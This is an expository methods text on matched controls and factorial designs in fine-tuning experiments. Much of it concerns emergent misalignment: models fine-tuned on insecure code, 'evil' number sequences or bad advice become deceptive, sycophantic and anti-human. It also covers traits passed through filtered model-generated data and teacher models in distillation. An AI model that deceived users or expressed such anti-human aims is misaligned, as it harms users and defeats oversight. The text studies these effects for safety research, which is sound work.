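The most informative control dataset paired the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to use in a class on security. The model trained on it did not become misaligned, as it should have if the code alone produced the effect. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers, since supplying insecure code looks malicious when the user asked for working code and isn't told about the flaws.

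The control supports the first half of this inference, that the code alone is not enough, better than it supports the second. In the peer-review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee suggested a simpler explanation. The educational requests might provide such a strong harmless context that it overrides whatever the model would otherwise learn from the code, without the model representing anyone's intent. The existing datasets can't distinguish between these explanations, but one might if its users mentioned that they were teaching a class and asked for ordinary working code, and the answers contained hidden vulnerabilities. This would keep the harmless context but restore the deception. If a model trained on this dataset became misaligned, Betley and colleagues' explanation would look much more plausible.

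The referee also asked for a control with harmless code but sinister vocabulary, in case words such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload" were responsible. The team replied that "exploit" and "kill" never appear in the dataset and that "payload" appears only five times in 6,000 examples, which seems a sufficient answer. They added that the educational dataset contains the same code, so any effect of vocabulary should have appeared there too. That argument is weaker, because a context that can override the effect of the vulnerabilities could presumably also override the effect of a few words.

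The secure-code control is also less closely matched than its description suggests. Betley and colleagues describe it as a "parallel dataset" with secure answers to all 6,000 prompts, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code dataset. The two datasets cover the same subject in the same format, but their users mostly ask for different things. This mismatch is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference in answers about enslaving humanity.

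### Controls for the source of the text

Betley and colleagues found a similar effect using data with almost no meaning. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue 14,927 sequences of numbers, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the prompt resembled the training data by placing a list of numbers before the question and requesting a short comma-separated answer.

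The control datasets were number sequences that GPT-4o had written with no special instruction or after an instruction to be helpful. Models trained on these showed almost no misalignment on any version of the questions. This rules out the number task, the question format and the use of GPT-4o's own output as explanations for the misalignment. The remaining explanation is the instruction and the traces it left in the numbers.

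Those traces can be invisible. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it generate numbers. They removed every answer that contained any of 34 numbers with negative associations. Training on the remaining answers could still cause misalignment. Two datasets can therefore look equally harmless but have different effects because different models generated them.

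This makes controls harder to construct, since researchers often use language models to write their data. If a misaligned model writes the harmful answers and an ordinary model writes the sound ones, the source of the text changes along with its content. Using the same model for both removes the most obvious difference, but its instructions still have to differ. The intentions of a dataset's creators can cause similar difficulties, which a later section discusses.

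### Thirteen datasets and their controls

Domingues and colleagues applied matched controls on a much larger scale. They took thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, including wrong advice on careers, cars and law, incorrect maths and insecure code. Twelve had a control with the same prompts but sound answers. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on every dataset and every control, which gave 104 pairs of fine-tuned models.

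Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. The team excluded questions on the subject of a model's training data to avoid counting what it had learned directly, so a model trained on insecure code faced no questions about malware. Two language models from different companies judged the answers.

Some models already deceived in more than half of the relevant tests before fine-tuning, so their rates had less room to rise. The team therefore divided each change by the largest increase possible:

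$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

Here $r_b(M)$ is the rate at which the original model $M$ shows behaviour $b$, and $r_b(M')$ is the rate after fine-tuning. A shift of zero means no change, a shift of one means the model now misbehaves every time, and a negative shift means it improved. For a model that starts at 54%, which is about average for deception, a shift of 0.43 is a rise to roughly 74%. The table shows the average shifts, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

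| Behaviour | Trained on harmful answers | Trained on control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.214 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
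| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |

Most of the controls had little effect, so the harmful answers account for nearly all of the difference. For deception, however, about a fifth of the difference comes from the controls, because models trained on sound answers deceived less than they had before. The last column therefore shows the effect of harmful answers compared with sound ones. The first column of figures shows how much worse a model gets than if it had not been fine-tuned.

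The pairs also help answer the objection that fine-tuning made the models less competent rather than worse behaved. For example, a model that has forgotten facts will seem to hallucinate more. On three ability tests, models trained on harmful answers lost 1.4 percentage points on average, and the controls gained 0.1. Forgetting could matter most for the four behaviours that the judges scored against a correct answer. For these, the average shift was 0.261 in the models trained on harmful answers and −0.023 in the controls. The 1.5-point gap in ability is unlikely to explain this difference.

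Chance is harder to rule out. Domingues and colleagues argue that training randomness can't explain the difference within a pair because both models used the same seed, although an appendix lists the seed among the things that differ. Even a shared seed would not rule it out, because the two sets of answers change the weights differently from the first step, and chance can then affect each run differently. There was only one run for each combination of model and dataset, so the result for any single pair could be a fluke, but the averages over 104 pairs are fairly safe.

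Measuring each behaviour separately also revealed effects that a single rate would have missed. On the eight questions from the original experiment, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average, yet their shift on discrimination was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A treatment model and its control could easily score the same on a short test and still behave differently.

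### Controls that change the model

One control did have a large effect. When Domingues and colleagues trained Ministral-3-14B on the secure code, the model's average shift was 0.275, higher than the 0.233 average for harmful datasets across all models. No other control exceeded 0.090. The secure code is also the only control in the study that doesn't reuse the prompts of its treatment dataset.

The cause is unclear. The different prompts don't explain why secure code would make a model misbehave, and none of the other seven models reacted this way to the same data. Ministral was the most easily shifted model in the study and lost the most ability in fine-tuning, so the training may have damaged it more generally, or this may have been an unlucky run. The team treats the result as a possible confounder, since part of Ministral's shift after training on insecure code may come from fine-tuning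 on code, whether or not it is secure. If they had assumed that secure code was harmless and skipped this run, they would have attributed the whole shift to the vulnerabilities.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) paired chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human-written answers. Both datasets made models broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers did so more. The researchers had expected the upvoted answers to be the positive version. Earlier work they cite had also found that fine-tuning on harmless answers can weaken a model's alignment.

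Comparing the two datasets still estimates the effect of using unpopular answers instead of popular ones, but it is less clear which feature of the answers causes that effect. Answers that readers vote down are probably shorter, ruder or more careless, as well as more often wrong. Data from real people avoids hidden traces of a language model, but the two datasets are less closely matched.

An experimenter also needs to check that the treatment worked. Two of the thirteen datasets in the study by Domingues and colleagues teach hallucination and sycophancy, which EMERGE measures directly. After training on hallucinated answers, Ministral had a hallucination shift of 0.995, close to the maximum, while Gemma-4-31B had a shift of 0.010 and Qwen3.8-27B had a shift of zero. Gemma and Qwen also had the smallest overall shifts in the study, at 0.079 and 0.001 respectively.

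This makes it doubtful that they resist emergent misalignment. They may just not have learned the bad behaviour, in which case their results can't show how far it generalises. Domingues and colleagues suggest a reason in the case of Qwen3.8-27B. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, and because of this model's unusual architecture, the added weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. The check is rough, as it used only 23 questions on hallucination and 71 on sycophancy, all on subjects absent from the training data.

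### Changing the format and keeping the content

The same method can isolate the effect of format if the content stays fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports causes more misalignment than insecure code. The advice datasets differ from the code in subject, but they also share a format: someone asks for advice and receives it.

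To test the format separately, the team rewrote bad medical advice as code and the insecure code as advice to programmers. They also made a code version of a dataset in which a chatbot expresses unpopular aesthetic preferences. In one example, the chatbot says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence.

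Changing the format reduced misalignment in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average. Format therefore affects misalignment in its own right, and a control dataset that accidentally changes it could produce a large difference unrelated to harmful content.

The models' internal workings changed too. From each misaligned model, Li and colleagues extracted a direction in its activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Adding this direction makes the model's answers more misaligned, and removing it makes them less so. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a Qwen model, the directions from training on medical advice and on aesthetic preferences had a similarity of 0.80, though the two datasets share little besides a conversational format. The similarity was only 0.46 between medical advice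 and the same advice written as code. By this measure, changing the format altered the direction more than changing the subject did.

The rewriting may not always have preserved the content. The music example is convincing because the sentence survives word for word, but the insecure code example is less so. In the original, the assistant writes a faulty check on web addresses without mentioning the fault, while in the advice version it also tells the user that the fault is fine and that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness". If the apparent intent of an answer matters, as Betley and colleagues believe, adding this false reassurance may have changed the feature that causes misalignment.

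Rewriting medical advice as code could do the opposite. In the original, a worried person asks about their health and gets a dangerous answer, while in the code version a programmer asks for a function. The medical error is the same, but it is less obvious that the assistant is harming anyone.

The direction of the effect is also in some doubt. Li and colleagues conclude that the advice format causes more misalignment than the code format, but they also describe drops from changing the format "from advice-seeking to coding, and vice versa". Taken literally, this means that insecure code became less harmful when they turned it into advice. That would not fit their conclusion, and it would suggest that rewriting weakens a dataset in either direction, perhaps by making the examples less natural. One could test this by translating the medical advice into code and back. If translating it back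 restored the original misalignment rate, the content must have survived and the format must have caused the drop.

The size of the effect also depends on the test. Li and colleagues used conversational questions, which are more like requests for advice than programming tasks. They found that the closer a question was to the training data in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Similarly, Betley and colleagues had found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in the form of Python code. Models trained on the code versions of the medical and aesthetic data might therefore give much more harmful answers on a test that asks for code. Li and colleagues' experiment shows how training format affects behaviour in ordinary conversation.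 Combining several training formats with several test formats, as in the designs of the next section, would show how general the result is.

### Reversing the treatment

In most of these experiments, the control either lacks the feature or replaces it with something neutral. Researchers can also use a control with the opposite feature and compare the sizes of the two effects. Domingues and colleagues did this to some extent with sound answers, which reduced deception by 0.11, while harmful answers increased it by 0.43. But no theory predicted this gap, so it is weak evidence about why either change happened.

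Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, did have a theory that made such a prediction. English speakers say "she donated the books to the library" but not "she donated the library the books", even though "she gave the library the books" is fine. Children learn this without anyone telling them. According to the theory, called statistical preemption, they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" in situations where "donated the library the books" would have worked equally well, and conclude that the second form is wrong.

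Guo and colleagues measured a language model's preference between the two forms by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each word:

$$\Delta S = \bar{S}(\text{unconventional form}) - \bar{S}(\text{conventional form})$$

The bars show averages over words and sentences, in bits per word. A larger $\Delta S$ means that the unconventional form has higher surprisal under the model relative to the conventional one.

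The researchers chose ten verbs with a moderate preference for the conventional form and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on different mixtures of the two forms. Each condition had 5,000 sentences and five runs with different seeds. Ten other verbs served as controls.

| Fine-tuning data | Change in $\Delta S$ (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Conventional form three times as frequent | +0.73 ± 0.07 |
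| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 ± 0.05 |
| Unconventional form three times as frequent | −0.29 ± 0.04 |
| Control verbs with balanced data | +0.03 ± 0.03 |

The first result alone would be weak evidence for preemption, because almost any theory of learning predicts that a language model will assign a construction a higher probability after recent, repeated exposure to it.

The reversed condition gives the theories something to disagree about. If the model only tracks frequency, tripling one form should have about the same effect as tripling the other, with the opposite sign. Surprisal is logarithmic, which makes this a reasonable expectation, since multiplying the odds by three and dividing them by three are equal steps on a logarithmic scale. With $A$ for the effect of amplifying the conventional form and $R$ for the effect of the reversed treatment, simple frequency learning predicts

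$$A + R \approx 0$$

Preemption predicts that $A$ will be larger in magnitude than $R$, because extra examples of the conventional form also make it block the alternative more strongly. Their sum should therefore be positive, and it was $0.73 - 0.29 = 0.44$ bits. The variation between seeds was much smaller, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge two other explanations that might predict the asymmetry, which would make it less informative. First, GPT-2's pretraining text already favoured the conventional form, so one treatment reinforced an existing preference while the other had to overcome it. It isn't obvious that this would produce the observed gap, because training usually changes a model more when the text is less predictable, and the unconventional form is the less predictable one. Second, the treatment may have spread to verbs with similar meanings and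 affected the target verbs indirectly. Verbs outside the treatment changed by only 0.02 bits on average, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

In the other conditions, making the two forms equally frequent had a larger effect than tripling the unconventional one. That makes sense only if the conventional form was originally more than three times as common, so that it was still ahead after the tripling. This seems unlikely for verbs with only a moderate preference. Balanced data also left the control verbs unchanged, while equal frequencies lowered $\Delta S$ by 0.43 for the target verbs, which is odd unless "balanced" meant something other than equal. These results cast some doubt on whether the two treatments were equally strong, as the asymmetry test requires.

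A better test would be to train models from scratch on text that favours neither form, then amplify each form by the same amount. If the asymmetry remained, a prior bias from pretraining could not explain it. Guo and colleagues agree that controlling the text from the beginning of training is the stronger approach.

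## Varying several data features together

Comparing a model with a matched control does not show whether a feature's effect depends on something the experimenter held fixed. Li and colleagues found that misalignment depends on both the content and the format of harmful training data, but harmful content might also do more damage in one format than in another. Testing this requires training a separate model on each combination of content and format, which statisticians call a factorial design.

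### A two-by-two example

In a hypothetical experiment, a team fine-tunes four copies of a model on answers to medical questions. Each copy gets a different combination of content (benign or harmful) and format (code or ordinary advice). The team then measures how often each copy gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| | Code format | Advice format | Effect of advice format |
|---|---|---|---|
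| Benign content | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Harmful content | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| Effect of harmful content | 7 points | 18 points | |

Harmful content adds 7 points in code format and 18 in advice format. The average of these, 12.5 points, is the main effect of harmful content. The difference between them, 11 points, is the interaction between content and format. Comparing the two effects of format gives the same interaction, since 12 minus 1 is also 11.

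A team that changed one feature at a time would train only three of these models. Starting from benign code, which gives a misalignment rate of 1%, it would find that harmful content adds 7 percentage points and the advice format adds 1. It would then expect a model with both changes to have a rate of 9%, when the true rate is 20%. Retraining the three models with more seeds would not reveal the missing 11 points, because they appear only in the model with both changes.

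The same relationships fit in one equation:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_{12}x_1x_2$$

Here $y$ is the misalignment rate, $x_1$ is 1 for harmful content and 0 for benign, and $x_2$ is 1 for advice and 0 for code. The coefficients are $b_0 = 1$, $b_1 = 7$, $b_2 = 1$ and $b_{12} = 11$. $b_1$ is the effect of harmful content in code format only, not its average effect.

Many experimenters use −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. The equation still reproduces all four rates, but $b_0$ becomes their mean (7.75), $b_1$ becomes half the main effect (6.25), and $b_{12}$ becomes a quarter of the difference of differences (2.75). The statistician Frank Yates defined the interaction in the 1930s as *half* the difference of differences, or 5.5 here, and many people still follow him. A published interaction is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

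### What a factorial design costs

The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher argued that varying two features is efficient even when a team cares about only one, as Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) recount in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. Suppose the team can do twelve training runs. If it changes one feature at a time, it has three groups of four runs, and each comparison uses eight of them. In a factorial design it has four groups of three, and every run contributes to both comparisons, with six runs on each side. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs of the same recipe, the variance of an estimated effect is $\sigma^2/2$ when changing one feature at a time and $\sigma^2/3$ in the factorial design.

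Fisher also thought conclusions from such an experiment apply more widely. Finding a harmful effect in both code and advice is better evidence about harmful content in general than any number of runs in code alone.

The interaction is harder to measure. With the same twelve runs, the difference of differences has a variance of $4\sigma^2/3$, four times that of a main effect, so estimating it with the same precision would take 48 runs. Halving the difference of differences, as Yates did, reduces its variance to that of a main effect, but it also halves the quantity being estimated.

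Jerzy Neyman, another founder of modern statistics, objected in 1935 that experimenters usually want to know a treatment's effect under particular conditions, not its average effect over the conditions they happened to include. He pointed out that an experiment of ordinary size can miss an interaction large enough to make the average misleading. Yates answered that nobody can detect an interaction without a factorial experiment, and later wrote that an experimenter who varies one factor and guesses the rest is only ignoring the problem.

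An example that Walwyn and colleagues take from a trial of text messages for smokers shows that both had a point. Among smokers who received neither of two sets of messages, 41% reported at one month that they were not smoking. Either set alone raised this to 43%, but both together lowered it to 31%. Someone who had tested each set separately might well have recommended sending both. The average effect of each set was −5 points, which matches neither the 2-point gain from sending it alone nor the 12-point drop from adding it to the other. Walwyn and colleagues conclude that much of the later argument in medicine arose because researchers wanted the effect of a treatment given alone but estimated its average effect instead.

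### Whether features interact depends on the scale

In the invented example, harmful content multiplies the misalignment rate by 8 in code format and by 10 in advice format, so there is almost no interaction on a multiplicative scale. Multiplying the separate effects of content and format predicts a rate of 1% × 8 × 2 = 16% for harmful advice, which is much closer to the true 20% than the 9% predicted by adding them.

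Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the formulas for both scales. If $p_{11}$ is the rate with both features, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ are the rates with one, and $p_{00}$ is the rate with neither, the interactions are

$$\text{additive: } p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00} \qquad\qquad \text{ratio: } \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}$$

No interaction means 0 on the additive scale and 1 on the ratio scale. In the example, the values are 11 points and 1.25, respectively. A third scale compares odds (the rate of misaligned answers divided by the rate of other answers) and gives 1.42. A team that fits a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, is using the odds scale, even if it didn't choose that scale deliberately.

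The ratio itself depends on which answers are counted. Harmful content lowers the share of answers that are *not* misaligned from 99% to 92% in code and from 98% to 80% in advice, relative losses of 7% and 18%. Domingues and colleagues' measure would give the same figures, since it divides each increase in misalignment by the largest increase possible. The interaction therefore remains large on their scale.

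There is usually no scale on which all interactions disappear. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the ratio scale, or both. In the example, a model trained on harmful advice would show no additive interaction only at a rate of 9%, and no ratio interaction only at 16%.

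Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it disappear. Reversals are not removable. For example, one set of text messages helped smokers who received nothing else but harmed those who also received the other set, and no rescaling changes that. Berrington de González and Cox still warn against looking only for reversals, because smaller interactions can also matter in practice.

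In one study of lung cancer, for example, smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. That is far below the 221 expected if the effects multiplied, and not clearly different from the 30.9 expected if they added. The additive scale was the relevant one because the researchers wanted to know whether to make a special effort to help asbestos workers stop smoking. On that scale, stopping seemed likely to prevent about as many cancers per person among these workers as among other smokers.

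A developer who wants to know how many harmful answers users will see should also use the additive scale. On that scale, the advice format makes the effect of harmful content much larger, even though there is almost no interaction in ratios. Someone studying how training works may care more about ratios, because they suggest that content and format act in separate steps whose effects multiply. However, four rates are weak evidence for such a mechanism. Publishing the rate for every combination is safest, because readers can then calculate the interaction on whichever scale they need.

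### Crossing the subject with the task

Experiments on emergent misalignment had mostly varied the subject of the training data, such as medicine or finance, while keeping to one kind of request, usually for advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied both by crossing three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). For every user message in the twelve combinations, a language model wrote a harmful answer and a sound one.

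The team fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on 4,100 harmful answers from each of the twelve cells and tested it on 400 new prompts from all twelve. This gave a grid of 144 misalignment rates. They did this for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The grid includes every pairing of training cell and test cell, so one can see what happens when only the domain or only the task changes between training and test.

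Misalignment spread easily to other domains but less easily to other tasks, and it was usually highest when the test task matched the training task. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine would also tutor badly in finance, but it was less likely to give a harmful critique. The two tasks therefore interact, since the effect of the training task depends on the test task. Advice and tutoring were a partial exception, as misalignment transferred strongly between them in both directions. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because both let the model tell the user what to do.

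The averages over all twelve test cells show a similar contrast. For the OLMo model, the misalignment rate was 24% after training on summaries, 47% after critiques, 52% after advice and 63% after tutoring. The rates for the three domains were 46%, 46% and 48%, so the subject of the harmful answers made almost no difference.

Some of the variation between tasks may come from how the team built and scored the data. A judge model rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. The team kept harmful training answers that scored below 30, or below 40 for summaries, because the stricter cutoff missed summaries that were harmful for leaving out important warnings. But they used a cutoff of 30 for every task when scoring the test answers. Summarisation models may therefore have been trained on less harmful answers, and the test may have missed some of the harm they learned.

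Tasks also differ in how much room they leave for harm. A model can easily give a harmful answer to someone who asks what to do about their husband, but it would struggle to summarise a passage about mathematics harmfully without writing nonsense. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate the room for harm as low, medium or high from the prompt alone, and models misbehaved more on prompts with higher ratings. To keep this difference from distorting the comparison between tasks, they built another test of 240 prompts across 29 domains, with equal numbers at each level for every task. Misalignment still depended on the task in this test, which is good evidence that differences in room for harm don't explain the whole pattern.

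A harder problem is that differences between domains and differences between tasks can't be measured on a common scale. Medicine, finance and sports are all domains where bad advice can injure or ruin someone. Summarising a passage and advising a patient are perhaps less alike than any two of these domains. A grid with more varied domains and more similar tasks could have given the opposite result.

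### Worlds built for the experiment

To control similarity, Askin and colleagues also created artificial languages. The basic unit is a hidden "step", which stands for an idea. Each step has its own small grammar that can express it as several strings of tokens, as people can phrase one idea in several ways. A domain is a set of 16 steps with rules about which can follow which. A prompt is a task label followed by a random path through three to six steps. The task is a rule for choosing the answer from the path.

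Each task has two possible rules, for example "give the last step" and "give the first step". The team arbitrarily called one aligned and the other misaligned. They trained a small model, the size of GPT-2, from scratch on both rules, then fine-tuned it to follow the aligned rule in every cell. They then trained it on the misaligned rule in a single cell for about ten steps and measured how often it switched to that rule in the other cells.

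In the simpler world, with five domains and six tasks, the misaligned rule spread completely across domains. Training in one domain on a task about repeated steps raised use of the misaligned rule on that task by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one with almost nothing in common with the training domain. On other tasks the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points, with larger increases on tasks whose rules also depended on position or counting.

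This result is less surprising than it looks, because the rules in this world depend only on the positions and frequencies of steps, not on which steps they are. A model that has learned a rule properly can therefore apply it in any domain. The second world provides a fairer test, because the answer in its main experiment depends on which of two groups a step belongs to. The team created three variants of the training task that shared progressively fewer group members with it, and three domains that were progressively less similar to the training domain. Transfer increased with both task similarity and domain similarity, but more strongly with task similarity. Because the two similarities are different quantities, the experiment can't show that task matters more than domain per unit of change. It does show, more clearly than the natural-language grid could, that each matters when the other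 is fixed.

Some rules were also harder to learn than others, and the team measured this difficulty by the aligned model's accuracy. Misalignment spread more widely from tasks that the model had learned well, possibly because the model used the same computation for them in every domain. This comparison has only six tasks, and they differ in more than difficulty.

Because the models were small, the team could also vary pretraining and fine-tuning together. They pretrained four models in which the misaligned rule made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the data, gave all four the same alignment training, and then fine-tuned each to be misaligned on either an easy task or a hard one. With the easy task, the rate of misaligned answers in other cells stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the pretraining mix. With the hard task, it rose from about 7% to 15% as the misaligned rule's share of the pretraining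 data increased. This is an interaction on both the additive and the ratio scale. With only the easy task, the team would have concluded that the pretraining mix hardly matters. However, the hard task also required the model to list several steps instead of one or two, so difficulty may not explain the difference.

By contrast, when Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned natural-language models on sound answers, almost any cell brought the misalignment rate close to zero, whether or not it matched the harmful data. One explanation is that all these models had extensive safety training before the experiment, so they were returning to a state they had already learned. As with the main grid, the team used a single seed for fine-tuning, so the results for individual cells are uncertain, but a pattern that holds in three model families is unlikely to be chance.

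### Separating the teacher from the text

In the earlier experiments with number sequences, a misaligned teacher model wrote the text that a student model learned to reproduce. The teacher and the text always changed together, so nobody could tell which one affected the student.

Askin and colleagues separated them using distillation. At each position in a text, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. The text can come from a model other than the teacher. In one experiment they used two misaligned models, one trained on bad medical tutoring and the other on bad sports summaries. Both models replied to the same prompts, and each served as the teacher on both sets of replies. The table gives the misalignment rates of the resulting students, which began as ordinary copies of Qwen3-14B.

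| Teacher | Writer of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 52.8 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 | 51.7 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 | 12.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

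Replacing the sports teacher with the medical one raised the average rate by 40.0 points with one text and by 35.3 with the other. Changing the writer moved it by at most 3.6 points. The pattern across the four tests also varied with the teacher rather than the writer. The same was true in four further crossings with other pairs of cells, although the teachers sometimes differed much less. In one, a medical tutor and a finance tutor produced similar averages and differed mainly in where their students misbehaved.

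Each teacher in the table passed on slightly more when it had also written the text, a small interaction with a difference of differences of 4.7 points. The corresponding figures in the other four crossings are 3.6, −1.1, 5.1 and 2.8. These figures are not fully independent, since some runs appear in more than one crossing, and they may not exceed the noise between runs.

These crossings vary the writer but not the prompts, and changing the prompts had a much larger effect. The Llama teachers had an average misalignment rate of 83%. Students trained on their replies to the 240 varied prompts reached 72%, while students trained on their answers to maths problems reached only 32%, despite having more than six times as many answers. The original model's rate was 7%. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment transfers and the data determine how much transfers.

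In a further test, an aligned teacher supervised misaligned students on the same harmful answers that had misaligned them. The students' misalignment rates fell from 75% to 3% for Llama and from 70% to under 1% for Qwen. So the wording of a text doesn't determine what a student learns from it in distillation.

That conclusion depends on the training method, however. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities are the training target and the text only supplies the contexts in which the student learns them, so we would expect the teacher to dominate. In ordinary fine-tuning, the text is the target, and the same harmful answers made the students misaligned in the first place. The crossing is most useful to developers who train one model on another's probabilities and hope that cleaning the text will keep it safe, because it suggests they should check the teacher too.

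### Running half of the combinations

Complete grids quickly become too large. Five features that are each present or absent make 32 combinations, and ten make 1,024. A fractional factorial design tests only a selected part of the grid, but this makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

The team in the invented example might also want to study answer length without training more than four models. It could use long answers for benign code and harmful advice, and short answers for the other two datasets, so that each content and each format comes with long answers once and short answers once. If length has no effect, the misalignment rates stay at 1%, 2%, 8% and 20%. The models trained on long answers then average (1 + 20)/2 = 10.5%, and those trained on short answers average (2 + 8)/2 = 5%. The team would wrongly conclude that long answers add 5.5 percentage points.

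Those 5.5 points are really the interaction between content and format, in Yates's halved form. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ stand for content, format and length, with values of −1 and +1, then $x_3 = x_1x_2$ in all four runs. No analysis can distinguish two effects that have the same pattern of pluses and minuses, which statisticians call aliased effects. According to NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, the estimate is the sum of the two effects, and interpreting it as the effect of length means assuming that the interaction is small, an assumption the handbook calls "sparsity of effects".

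Larger fractions allow safer assumptions, and statisticians use a design's *resolution* to grade how safe they are. The four-run example has resolution III, where main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. Four factors in eight runs can reach resolution IV, where, as NIST explains, main effects are aliased at worst with three-factor interactions, but two-factor interactions are still aliased with each other. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used this kind of design to test four aids for a coding agent, because adding or removing one aid at a time would miss two that help only in combination. The researchers also tested the combination they predicted would be best, which the fraction had left out. In a resolution V design, as *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) notes, no main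 effect or two-factor interaction is aliased with any other, so only interactions of three or more factors can distort them.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution V design to train small language models. The five factors were choices of architecture and optimiser, and all the models trained on the same web text. The study is useful here because the arithmetic would be the same if each factor added or removed a source of training data.

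The switches are a gate on the output of the attention mechanism (G), an optimiser called Muon (M), extra normalisation (S), layers divided into specialised "experts" (E), and a hybrid design that replaces most of the attention layers (H). Sengupta coded each as +1 for on and −1 for off and ran the 16 combinations in which

$$x_G\,x_M\,x_S\,x_E\,x_H = +1$$

The 16 models are the five with one switch on, the ten with three on, and the one with all five on. Each was trained with two seeds, giving 32 runs of about 300 million tokens each. The outcome was the model's average error, in nats, in predicting the next token of new text.

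For each switch, Sengupta took the average error of the eight combinations with it on and subtracted the average error of the eight with it off. On average, experts lowered the error by 0.098 nats, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019, while the gate raised it by only 0.002. But when every other switch was off, adding the gate lowered the error by 0.019 nats. A developer who had tested the gate only in that setting would have judged it about as useful as the extra normalisation.

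For each pair of switches, the calculation gives half the difference between one switch's effect when the other is on and its effect when the other is off, as Yates defined it. The largest values were about 0.012 nats, so turning one switch on changed the effect of another by about 0.024 nats. The value for the gate and Muon was +0.0116, so the gate seemed to help less in models that used Muon.

### What repeats can show

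With one seed, the design has 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate: an overall mean, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions. That leaves no results for measuring chance variation. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats the typical size of the estimates as noise. This implied a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats between runs of the same recipe, and only the effects of experts, Muon and the hybrid were distinguishable from noise.

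The second seed allowed a direct estimate. If $\delta_c$ is the difference between the two runs of combination $c$, its variance is twice that of a single run, so half of $\delta_c^2$ estimates the run variance. Sengupta averaged this over 15 combinations and included the spread $s_H^2$ of five runs of the sixteenth, the model with only the hybrid on:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{19}\Bigl(4s_H^2 + \sum_{c}\frac{\delta_c^2}{2}\Bigr)$$

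The sum covers the 15 combinations with two runs each. It gave a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of 0.0036 nats, less than a fifth of the first estimate. Lenth's method had overstated the noise because many of the effects were real. With two seeds, a measured effect has a standard error of $\hat\sigma/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.0013 nats, and Sengupta set the margin for all 15 effects together at 0.0043 nats. The extra normalisation and six of the pairwise interactions exceeded this margin. The calculation assumes that all combinations are equally noisy and that their errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because models with the same seed trained on identical batches.

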